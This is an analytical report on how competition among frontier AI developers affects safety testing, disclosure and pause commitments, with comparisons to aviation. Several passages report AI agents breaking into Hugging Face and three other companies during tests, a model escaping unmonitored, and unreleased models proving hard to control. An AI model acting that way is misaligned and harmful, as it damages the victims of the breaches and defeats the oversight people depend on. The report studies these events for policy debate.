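Commercial aviation is the usual example of a competitive industry that became very safe. Higgins counts about 185,000 deaths in civilian aviation accidents since powered flight began, in *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation*. The risk of dying as a passenger on a US airline is now below one in 98 million. A crash is impossible to hide, frightens customers and kills the airline's own crew, so airlines have strong reasons of their own to prevent one. Regulators also have to approve an aircraft before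 it carries passengers, and they can ground it later.

Higgins explains that anyone who works in the aviation system can report a problem anonymously and without punishment, and that safety analysts pool the reports to look for signs of trouble before an accident happens. He adds that airlines agreed not to compete on safety. If so, aviation is a better example of companies excluding safety from competition than of competition making an industry safe.

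Will Hunt reached a somewhat different view in a 2020 report on how aviation is adopting AI. According to Gupta's summary, *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI* (2020), Hunt saw a "gentle race to the top", in which firms push one another's standards up, and found that companies were trying AI first in systems whose failure would not endanger the aircraft. Neither account compares aviation with and without competition. Better engines, training and air traffic control also made flying safer, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the way airlines compete.

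The Boeing 737 MAX exposed the limits of this system. After Airbus announced the A320neo, a more fuel-efficient version of its best-selling jet, Boeing responded by updating the 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. It added software called MCAS, which was meant to make the MAX handle like the previous 737 (Lala, 2019). In October 2018 and again in March 2019, false sensor readings caused MCAS to push an aircraft's nose down repeatedly. Both aircraft crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

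A September 2020 report by the majority staff of the US House transportation committee concluded that Boeing was under great financial pressure to compete with the A320neo, which led it to cut costs and protect its schedule. The MAX's similar handling to earlier 737s helped Boeing sell it as an aircraft that 737 pilots could fly without costly simulator training. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed that training. The report also found that Boeing withheld information about MCAS from regulators and pilots, and that the US regulator had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees.

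An inquiry into one aircraft can't establish that Boeing would have been more careful without Airbus. A monopolist would also want to save on design and training, though it would have less reason to hurry. The case does show that even a very large penalty for failure may not prevent a shortcut. US authorities grounded the MAX for 20 months, but before the crashes airlines and passengers couldn't see what was wrong with it and relied on a regulator that itself relied on Boeing.

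### The conditions that separate the two outcomes

These industries differ in what buyers can see, who suffers, how soon a failure shows and who inspects:

| Industry | Can buyers see quality? | Who suffers if it is low? | When does failure show? | Who inspects? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structures | Yes, but being first earns more | Later researchers | When the archive scores the structure | The archive |
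| Emissions tests | They see the result, and want a pass | Everyone who breathes the air | Seldom, for any one car | The state, through audits |
| English hospitals after 2006 | Partly | Patients | Often within weeks | National regulators |
| Airlines and aircraft | Crashes, but not design flaws | Mostly passengers and crew | At once in a crash | Regulators, partly through manufacturers' staff |

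No single condition seems to be enough to stop competition from lowering quality. Competition lowered quality in structural biology even though anyone could look up the quality scores, and it was associated with lenient emissions tests even though the state audited garages. Competition does the most good when buyers can recognise poor quality, are harmed by it themselves and can switch to another seller.

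Customers of AI developers can detect some faults. A business whose AI system leaks its files or gives its clients bad advice will probably notice and may switch to another supplier, so competition should make models more reliable in these respects. But customers can't easily tell how long a developer tested a model for dangerous abilities or how well it guards the model's parameters. If developers behave like the English hospitals of the 1990s, they will improve the parts of safety that customers can see and neglect the rest.

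Some customers will also want less safety. A person whose request is refused by one model can try a competitor's, much as a driver whose car fails an inspection can try another garage. Many refusals are overcautious, and a developer that drops those improves its product without endangering anyone. But if a model helps someone it should have refused, such as a person planning a cyberattack, the victims are outsiders who can't respond by taking their business elsewhere.

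Failures in AI also become apparent at very different speeds. Users find ordinary faults within days of a release, and the developer can correct them. The theft of a model's parameters may go undetected for months. The aviation industry survived a long series of accidents and used what it learned from each to make later flights safer. AI developers may be able to learn from small accidents in the same way, but not from a catastrophe like the one in the formal models, which ends the race for everyone.

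Safety checks in frontier AI look more like those at the garages than those at the airlines. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), a paper on managing the risks of frontier AI, describes developers' safety practices as highly opaque and says that the companies themselves, or evaluators they hire, do most of the checking. An evaluator that depends on developers for work has a reason to be lenient, as a garage does with its regular customers. Bond issuers pay the agencies that rate their bonds, and a study cited by Bennett and colleagues found that ratings rose after a third agency entered the market. More competition among AI evaluators could weaken their tests in the same way if developers could still choose which evaluator to hire.

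## What developers did with testing, safety reports and written commitments

Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that developers were still doing most of their own safety testing in November 2026. Outsiders therefore see little of this work beyond leaked testing schedules, published safety reports and written policies. This evidence shows that developers have cut back on testing, safety reports and written commitments since 2025. It is harder to establish that they did so because of their rivals. The companies explained most of the cuts, but they mentioned competitors only in the written policies.

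### Testing time at OpenAI

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test new models for dangerous abilities. Testers sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. The Financial Times relied on eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary on Investing.com. The newspaper also reported that the tests had become less thorough and had fewer resources.

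OpenAI replied that it had automated much of the work. The Decoder reports that Johannes Heidecke, who was responsible for this testing, thought automation gave the company "a good balance". Four days after the newspaper's story, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) made a similar argument. The company said it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and that automated tests could "keep up with this faster cadence". Experts would continue to do slower "deep dives".

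Some of the reduction in testing time is reasonable. GPT-4 was a new generation of model, while many releases in 2025 were smaller steps, and a computer can rerun a set of questions in hours. But automation doesn't explain why testers would have fewer resources for the remaining work. OpenAI's safety group orders a deep dive when it wants more evidence than the automated tests provide, and OpenAI lists laboratory studies of biological risk as one example. Some deep dives can't be finished in a week, so they are hard to use when a release is only days away.

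The press accounts link the shorter tests to OpenAI's race against Google, Meta and xAI. The timing fits, since OpenAI had no close rival while it was testing GPT-4 but had several by 2025, and in the model by Armstrong and colleagues a leader cuts safety as its lead shrinks. But much else changed between those dates, and a "faster cadence" could mean that OpenAI released models more often because it was able to or because its rivals did. Apart from what some staff have said about the company's motives, the claim that competition shortened the tests is an inference.

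The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which graded AI companies in July, put OpenAI first for risk assessment because it tested for more dangers and worked with a wider range of outside testers. After its models broke into another company's systems in July, OpenAI introduced tougher safety requirements. In November, it acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* that these requirements "slow the pace of model releases". OpenAI faced as much competition as before, so a serious incident can apparently outweigh the pressure to release quickly, at least for a while.

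Rapid development also undermines the tests that developers do run. Anthropic (2026) said in February that it had supported an extensive laboratory trial on biological risk, but that such studies take so long that more powerful models can appear before they finish. Human uplift trials measure how much access to an AI model increases people's ability to do harm, by comparing people who have the model with people who don't. The Future of Life Institute found that no company had run one on the flagship model the institute assessed. One company can't easily fix this by waiting for results, because if others continue, the results will describe a model that the rest of the industry has already overtaken.

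### Late and missing safety reports

A system card is most useful on the day a model comes out, when customers and researchers are deciding how much to trust it. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published a card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without one. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its card about six weeks later.

Google explained that its first release was experimental. OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 didn't need a separate card because it wasn't a frontier model, although the company promoted it as better than GPT-4o at coding. Both explanations depend on categories the companies define themselves. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, for instance, OpenAI assesses every frontier model it plans to release, but it assesses an incremental update only if the model's capabilities have grown unexpectedly. An internal group decides unclear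 cases.

Neither answer mentions rivals. The three competitors' lapses, all in under four months, may reflect a weakening standard, with each company less willing to delay a finished model while its staff wrote the report. But nobody has shown that any of them would have published on time if the others had, and a monopolist might also neglect a document that brings in no customers.

Developers' practices varied in 2026. For information sharing, the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic a B+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B-, and xAI a D. Its reviewers found documented testing at the first three companies, though Google DeepMind's reports were somewhat less detailed. One reviewer saw "gaping holes" in xAI's reports, which had no data on whether the company's models could do AI research.

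Anthropic has also introduced a Risk Report, which it promises to publish every three to six months. The report must cover all its public models and some internal ones, and explain why the company considers the remaining risks justified. Laws have also had an effect. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to show how its practices fit new requirements in California and the European Union. Where disclosure has improved, it would be hard to tell how much is due to the companies' own initiative and how much to these legal duties.

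### OpenAI's clause on less careful rivals

OpenAI's framework of April 2025 sets two levels of dangerous capability. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one with Critical capability could open new ones. OpenAI promises not to release a model at either level until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The framework also covers what the company may do if a competitor is less careful.

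If another developer releases a system at one of these levels without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires of itself. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, share supporting information, and keep its own safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer". OpenAI says it added this last condition to avoid a race to the bottom.

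OpenAI's reason is that a careless rival limits how much good OpenAI's own safeguards can do. As a made-up example, suppose that 1,000 people a year would ask a model for help with a cyberattack and that OpenAI's safeguards turn away 900 of them. If a rival releases an equally capable model that turns nobody away, and all 900 switch to it, then all 1,000 get help despite OpenAI's safeguards. If half of the 900 gave up instead, the safeguards would still stop 450 people.

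The same reasoning can also keep companies from adding safeguards. If neither company had them, each could truthfully claim that its own model made no difference, because adding safeguards alone would not lower the total. Together, they could cut it from 1,000 to 100.

The condition about staying more protective prevents a downward spiral between two companies that both follow it, since they can't both keep undercutting each other. But it allows any number of careful developers to lower their protections to just above the level of the least careful one. OpenAI's safety group also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models in its ordinary decisions about whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, and the framework attaches none of the clause's conditions to that step.

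Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported criticism of the clause from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, and others. They also noted that OpenAI no longer tracked mass manipulation as a danger under the framework. OpenAI's explanation, which didn't involve competitors, was that persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm and that it would deal with the problem through rules on how people use its products.

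The clause shows that OpenAI expects its rivals' behaviour to affect its own safety standards. It sets the terms on which OpenAI could lower those standards, but does not itself lower them. OpenAI has to announce any such change, so outsiders should learn of it. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, so the clause may not last in this form.

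### Anthropic's withdrawn promise to pause

According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, Anthropic promised in the first version of its safety framework, published in September 2023, to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Version 3.0 of the framework, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer contains that promise. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

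Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a "collective action problem". If one developer paused to add protections while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The careful developer would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. This is close to a textbook description of the Moloch trap, and Anthropic believes it describes its own situation. Of the changes described here, this one has the clearest evidence that competition was a reason.

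But Anthropic adds that the situation "has not yet arisen". It gave up the promise because of what it expected rivals to do. It had other reasons too. Its tests often couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which weakened its case for asking others to act. Governments had moved more slowly than it had hoped. And no company could achieve some of the protections it might need on its own. A RAND report that Anthropic cites describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

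A monopolist would face that last obstacle too, but it could wait until the protections existed. A company with rivals has to consider what happens while it waits. Anthropic says it met its existing standard, ASL-3, which is aimed mainly at chemical and biological weapons, on its own and at reasonable cost. It withdrew the promise before reaching the levels where keeping it would have been expensive.

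A sceptic could say that this is exactly when a company would drop a promise it never meant to keep. The policy offers a way to test that, because an appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in particular competitive situations:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will very soon have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
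| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To match or exceed their protections, and delay until it does |
| It has strong evidence that a competitor has adopted a much better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

"Highly capable" here means able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year. One would expect the first two promises from a developer that felt trapped, not from one that simply thought the risk was worth taking.

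But the promises are hard to trigger. Anthropic has to be confident about its competitors' unreleased models or private safeguards, and it concedes that it will often lack the information to be. When the evidence is unclear, the appendix doesn't require it to delay. This lack of information matters in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where restraint depends on how quickly each firm can see what the other is doing.

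Anthropic added some checks on its use of the argument. If it relies heavily on the claim that rivals' models make its own less significant, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its mission, must both approve the decision. It must also compare its protections with its competitors' in the Risk Report. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from July 2026, still had the appendix on competitors.

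The Future of Life Institute reports that Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped pledges to pause. One of its reviewers blamed Anthropic for undermining safety frameworks "across the board". That doesn't quite fit the order of events, because OpenAI introduced its clause ten months before Anthropic's change. Anthropic, in turn, based its decision on what rivals might do in future, not on OpenAI's clause. Several developers loosened their commitments for similar reasons, but there is little sign that they matched each other step by step, as they would in a race to the bottom.

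### Safeguards inside the companies

Testing a model before release offers less protection if the company is already using it widely. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that external testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". The Institute adds that no other company disclosed how its external tests relate to internal use, so OpenAI may be no worse than the others, just more open.

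At a briefing in Washington on 29 September 2026, Alan Chan of GovAI said that models inside the companies "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed" (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). He thought this was potentially a factor in some recent incidents but did not identify any.

OpenAI said that it had intentionally left safeguards off during the test in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Its first account described the models as having "reduced cyber refusals". Anthropic said that its Claude models were running without the monitoring and filters it uses on public versions when they breached three companies during tests.

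OpenAI's framework calls for testing a version of the model that rarely refuses, to find out what a determined attacker could get it to do. Turning refusals off in such a test therefore isn't necessarily a shortcut. The weakness was that OpenAI didn't watch that version closely enough. The Next Web reports that OpenAI admitted it had never monitored the model that escaped. OpenAI has since made a new form of monitoring, which uses roughly 20% more computing power, mandatory for its most capable training runs. It also now monitors internal models that use tools.

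That 20% is a rare published figure for the extra computing a safeguard requires. A company with a fixed supply of chips that applied the monitoring to everything could do about a sixth less work with them. Companies in a race would be reluctant to give that up, and they have an obvious use for an unreleased model that speeds up their own research. This motive is an inference, since in the quoted remarks Chan describes what the companies left out but not why.

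### Grading the companies

The Future of Life Institute's Index is the broadest attempt to compare developers. For the July 2026 edition, its staff collected evidence on nine companies under 37 headings, up to 3 June, and sent each company a questionnaire. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas. The Institute averaged the reviewers' grades within each area and then averaged the areas:

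| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Score out of 4.3 | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F | F |
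| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | F | F |

"Existential safety" means preparing for AI that might match or exceed people and escape their control. It was also the weakest area in the December edition. Fortune (2025) reported that every company got a D or F on it. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described the July results as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a lasting replacement.

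Of the eight companies graded in both editions, four got a lower grade in the second and one got a higher grade. The editions aren't strictly comparable, because the Institute added headings on safety incidents and military work, which could lower a company's grade even if the company had changed nothing. OpenAI's C is also only 0.02 short of a C+, and the Institute calls it a C+ in one place in its text.

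The grades depend heavily on what companies choose to publish. The Institute can't check their claims and lacks good information on matters such as how well they guard their models against theft. Only five of the nine companies returned the questionnaire, and returning it is one of the 37 headings. Another is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, which the Institute campaigns for. Reviewers could weight the headings as they liked, and not all of them graded every area. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) adds that the scores don't certify how safely a model performs in use.

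The gaps between the top and bottom grades are too large for these problems to fully explain. Anthropic and xAI sell to many of the same customers, but Anthropic has a detailed framework while xAI, according to the Institute, shows no evidence of a meaningful safety team, so competition alone can't explain the difference. The owners' priorities probably matter, and a company's position may too, since the best grades went to the three leaders. Developers with a lead may have more resources to spare for safety work, or those behind may be cutting it to catch up, as the trailing team does in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Larger companies may also be better at producing the documents that reviewers read. Grades from a single date aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

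### The case for a race to the top

Anthropic hoped from the beginning that competition could raise standards as well as lower them. In a race to the top, a leading developer sets an example that puts pressure on its rivals to match it. Once the leader shows that a safeguard is practical, other companies can no longer claim that it can't be done, and customers, employees and officials start asking why those companies don't have it. Governments may then require the safeguard by law, which binds even the companies that ignored the example.

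Much of this happened with safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, which credited other organisations for publishing such policies and urged the rest of the industry to do the same. Google DeepMind published its own in May 2024. By July 2026, five of the nine companies in the Index had one. Anthropic also says that some companies have adopted filters against biological-weapons requests similar to its own. Anthropic and GovAI both trace laws in California, New York and the European Union partly to these voluntary frameworks.

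OpenAI's acknowledgement is the most persuasive evidence of Anthropic's influence, because it comes from the company that followed Anthropic's example. The later frameworks are harder to credit to Anthropic. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised governments that they would publish frameworks, and Meta and xAI published theirs early the next year, around the deadline. Public pressure from governments could have produced those frameworks without any race. Mistral made the same promise but still had no framework two years later.

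The measures that spread most easily also demanded fairly little of developers. A framework takes some staff time, and Anthropic found its biological-weapons filters affordable. But developers have since weakened the promise to pause, which could have made a leading company fall behind. Anthropic's promise to copy a rival's better protections is limited in the same way, since it doesn't commit the company to a delay. This pattern fits the formal models, in which the trap arises only where safety puts a developer at a disadvantage.

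Supporters of the race to the top can fairly answer that the frameworks gave outsiders written commitments to hold companies to, such as the promise to pause that Anthropic has been accused of withdrawing. Because the frameworks are public, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute can complain that they often lack measurable thresholds, independent audits and clear authority to stop a release. Anthropic also says that its framework led its staff to build stronger protections sooner, a benefit that doesn't depend on rivals.

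A newer example is the plan to place outside evaluators inside the companies. Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to this in September 2026, and Sam Altman then said that OpenAI intended to do the same. InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026), a Greek news report, adds that the two companies and Google DeepMind had been working together on a safety framework for several weeks, though OpenAI's head of policy gave no details. If the evaluators get real access, this would be harder to match than a published policy, because they could see unreleased models and their findings could lead to delays.

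Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI company Cohere, objected that leading developers' calls for stricter safety could protect their lead by letting them write the rules for everyone else. His company stands to lose from such rules, so he isn't neutral. But a standard that only the richest developers can afford could both improve safety and shut out competitors.

OpenAI has moved away from relying on example. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* describes a post in which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, acknowledged that pausing its most capable models in September 2026 had hurt the company competitively. They called for common standards so that developers who put safety first would not be at a disadvantage.

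## What people inside the companies say about competitive pressure

Anthropic suffered for holding back four years before OpenAI did. In the summer of 2022 it finished training the first version of Claude, which was far more powerful than any chatbot its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had seen. Perrigo reports in *Inside Anthropic*, a 2024 TIME profile, that Amodei kept Claude back for more safety testing because he worried about the consequences of releasing it and didn't want to set off a race to build more dangerous systems.

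OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later, and the race began anyway. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023. In a podcast interview reported by NDTV, Amodei said his company felt able to release its model once somebody else had started the "arms race". He thought the delay had probably given the world a few extra months, but said it had been "very commercially expensive" because Anthropic probably gave up the lead in consumer AI. Perrigo puts the likely cost in the billions of dollars.

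Amodei compared the decision to a prisoner's dilemma, in which the market rewards companies that take risks and punishes responsible ones. Anthropic's behaviour fits a stag hunt at least as well, a game in which each company does best by holding back as long as the others do. Anthropic held back until another company released such a product, but in a prisoner's dilemma it would have gained by releasing first. A company willing to give up money for safety, however, might have acted the same way in either game.

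Competition clearly affected when Anthropic released Claude. It's less clear that competition affected how carefully the company tested the model, since Anthropic had roughly half a year or more for testing before the release. The account also comes from the man who made the decision, and it flatters his company.

### The argument that stopping alone achieves nothing

In February 2026, when Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" to stop training models while competitors continued (Fortune, June 2026).

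The reasoning is roughly that a developer that stops building frontier models loses revenue, and without revenue or investors it can't afford to train the next one. In 2024 Amodei expected a frontier model to cost about $1 billion to train that year, and Perrigo reports that the next generation looked likely to cost nearer $10 billion. Researchers who want to work on the most capable models can move to a company that still builds them. The developer also loses influence over policy. Amodei hoped that by studying powerful systems, Anthropic could gather strong enough evidence to convince officials of any danger it found. He also hoped to start a race to the top on safety, which is harder for a company that has dropped out. Its rivals build the technology anyway, perhaps with less care.

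Lost revenue is the best-supported part of this argument, given what Anthropic lost by waiting in 2022. Investors add to the pressure. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public at multi-trillion-dollar valuations, which they would have to justify with better and better models. The claim about staff is weaker, since some researchers leave because their employer is racing.

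The effect of one company pausing depends on how far ahead it is. Suppose the leading developer is four months ahead of the second and eight months ahead of the third. A pause by the third would not slow the frontier, but if the leader paused, nobody would build anything more advanced until the second caught up. That would take about four months, or less if the second attracted the leader's customers and investors. Amodei believes the world gained a similar delay of a few months in 2022. Anthropic was again among the leaders in 2026, so Kaplan's claim seems too strong if a delay of a few months has any value.

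The argument also doesn't settle how fast a developer needs to go. A developer has to be near the frontier to study advanced models, but it doesn't have to be ahead of everyone else. Claude 3, which Anthropic released in March 2024, was by some measures the most capable model then available to the public. Perrigo notes that critics thought Anthropic was increasing the pressure on its competitors by building such models.

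Every developer can make the same argument, so all of them may continue even if they would all prefer to stop.

### Resignations from 2020 to early 2026

Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team for controlling AI more capable than people, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". His complaint about OpenAI's priorities could apply whether the company felt forced to keep up with rivals or simply wanted to sell more.

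Leike then joined Anthropic, which Amodei and six other senior staff founded in early 2021 after leaving OpenAI in late 2020. Perrigo writes that Amodei had come to worry that market incentives could undermine safety, though Amodei himself explained the move in terms of trust and shared values. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, each firm puts a larger share of its budget into speed when the industry's resources are divided among more firms. People who leave over safety and start a rival company may therefore intensify the race they were worried about.

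Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reports that two more researchers left in February 2026, one from Anthropic, partly to write poetry, and one from OpenAI, over ethical concerns. By September, Fortune (2026) counted at least five notable departures or mass statements over safety at frontier developers since 2023. That is a small number for companies with thousands of employees, but many people who share the concern may stay to work on the problem.

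### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of several developers published a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. In early August the programmer Simon Willison put the number at 1,324. The signatories included Amodei, Kaplan and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

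They wrote that AI might soon automate AI research and make progress too fast for people to understand or control. They said every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration", and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing AI progress.

The letter's signatories asked for preparations for a slowdown, not for one to begin now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that many of the signatories he had talked to "don't want a pause" but want to have the option later (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

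*Pacing the Frontier* (GitHub user akrolsmir, 2026) contains a copy of the first day's signatures and the 70 public comments. About 20 mention a race or competition, and a few describe an effect on safety work. Jon Wolverton, an engineer at Google, wrote that AI companies seemed "constrained by competition to minimize their work on catastrophic risks". Grace Atwood of Anthropic wrote that safety gets brief attention before everyone returns to the race. Jeremy Hadfield, also of Anthropic, had seen the pace of AI pressure companies to cut corners, though he didn't think progress was dangerously fast yet.

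These comments are closer to direct evidence of a Moloch trap than the letter, which is about the pressure not to slow down and doesn't mention skipped tests. But none of the 70 commenters named a test or safeguard that their employer had cut because of a rival, though they may not have been free to do so.

Some commenters hoped the letter itself would make coordination easier. Jeff Klingner of Google wrote that coordination becomes possible once people at companies in the United States and China see that all the others also want to slow down. He would be right if each company prefers to slow down when the others do (a stag hunt), but not if each would still gain by racing ahead (a prisoner's dilemma).

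The signatories also disagreed about which rivals mattered most. Alex Zhao of OpenAI thought American companies could coordinate fairly easily and that competition with China was the much larger threat. His colleague Dylan Moore supported tools for pacing but didn't want the United States to slow down while competitors continued. A promise from another American company wouldn't be enough to persuade people who share these views to slow down.

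It is hard to tell how widely other employees share the signatories' concerns. The newsletter thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes Andrew Trask's estimate of the share of staff who had signed by the first evening, which uses headcounts from LinkedIn:

| Company | Signatures | Staff | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google, including DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

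People who didn't sign may have disagreed with the letter, not seen it, or not wanted to take a public position. Of the first 1,134 signatories, 267 withheld their names.

However, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Employees of the two companies were therefore hardly defying their employers by signing. Anthropic's chief executive had also signed, which may partly explain why the company's employees made up nearly half of the signatories. A survey asking a random sample of staff whether they had seen safety work cut to keep up with a rival would be much better evidence.

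### Two warnings in September 2026

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed the letter but went further than it did. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), he recalled a night in 2023 when early results convinced him that he would see machines meaningfully smarter than people in his lifetime. He also wrote that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*).

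Pachocki thought the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly was the need to defend people against other AI, but he warned that this need must not become "an excuse for recklessness" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The argument doesn't depend on profit, so it could persuade someone who cares only about safety. But if several developers accept it, each new model becomes another danger for the others to defend against, which gives them all another reason to hurry.

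Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic two days after Pachocki's essay appeared. He told Axios that he left after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026). Giving up those shares makes it harder to dismiss his warnings as an attempt to raise Anthropic's value. He still held shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, but he had criticised both companies.

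Coxon said that a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners" or "skip steps in the oversight process". He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, so his warning is a prediction about Anthropic. His account of what he saw is easier to believe because it doesn't help his case, but four months is a short time and a researcher doesn't see every decision.

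He also described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pushing ahead. If he is right, some of the pressure comes from mistaken beliefs about rivals, and in a stag hunt such beliefs can be enough to start a race.

### The Axios interviews of November 2026

By November, people inside the companies were arguing over whether some models should ever be released. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates at the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the most powerful unreleased models could be safely released, and that these models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models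 altogether.

Researchers and other employees told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety. Several thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. These concerns differ somewhat from the claim that rivals force the companies to cut safety. A monopolist could also put profits first, and an executive who doesn't grasp a risk may ignore it without pressure from competitors.

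In their quoted replies, neither company denied that employees had these fears. OpenAI pointed to its new safety requirements. Anthropic said that it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow more security work.

Some of those involved suggested keeping the most advanced models inside the companies and selling only limited products based on them. This would keep the models away from criminals, but it wouldn't necessarily slow the race, because a developer could still use an unreleased model to build the next one. Rivals would also see less of what the developer was doing, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing breaks down if a firm can hide its progress for long enough. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe".

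Developers work with models weeks before the public sees them, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out, so they are in a good position to judge what the models can do. Early access helps them much less in judging why executives made a particular decision. We also can't tell from these interviews how common the fears are, because some of the sources were outside the companies and worried people have more reason to talk to a reporter.

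### Competition as an excuse

A company that says its rivals leave it no choice is also excusing itself, and its claim is hard to disprove because nobody can observe how it would act without rivals. One partial test is whether it supports rules that would bind its rivals too. Alex Bores, a New York state assembly member, accused technology companies of saying one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals to require outside audits in Massachusetts and other states, as Axios reported alongside Pachocki's warning. Those efforts count against the idea that OpenAI is trapped, although a trapped developer could also object to a bill's details or prefer a national law.

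Employees can make a similar excuse, that somebody else would do the work if they resigned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI over safety concerns in 2024, doesn't accept this. He told Mills in September that the people involved in scaling up AI "are doing something wrong". He also described a continuous discussion inside the companies about whether they should stop and whether they were "the good guys".

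A single researcher is usually easier to replace than a leading company, so the excuse is more plausible for an employee than for an employer. But it leaves out the effect a resignation can have on other people. Coxon's post announcing his departure got more than 115 million views within about a day, and the head of alignment science at the company he was leaving publicly agreed with him about the danger.

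## Cyberattacks, biological weapons and the people who bear the risk

AI companies that cut corners on safety would pay for only part of the resulting damage. A developer that releases a model early collects the extra revenue. If criminals then use the model to lock up a hospital's records, the hospital and its patients bear most of the loss, and whoever maintains the software they broke into has to repair it. These losses are externalities because the people who bear them had no say in the release date.

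Suppose a developer earns an extra $50 million by releasing a model a month early, before its staff have finished testing the safeguards, and that the early release adds a 1% chance of a cyberattack that does $10 billion in damage. The expected damage is $100 million. If the developer would bear a tenth of it, through lawsuits and lost customers, it expects to gain $40 million by releasing early, while everyone else expects to lose $90 million. A monopolist would also have this incentive, but competition strengthens it, because a developer that waits could lose customers to a rival as well as missing out on a month's revenue.

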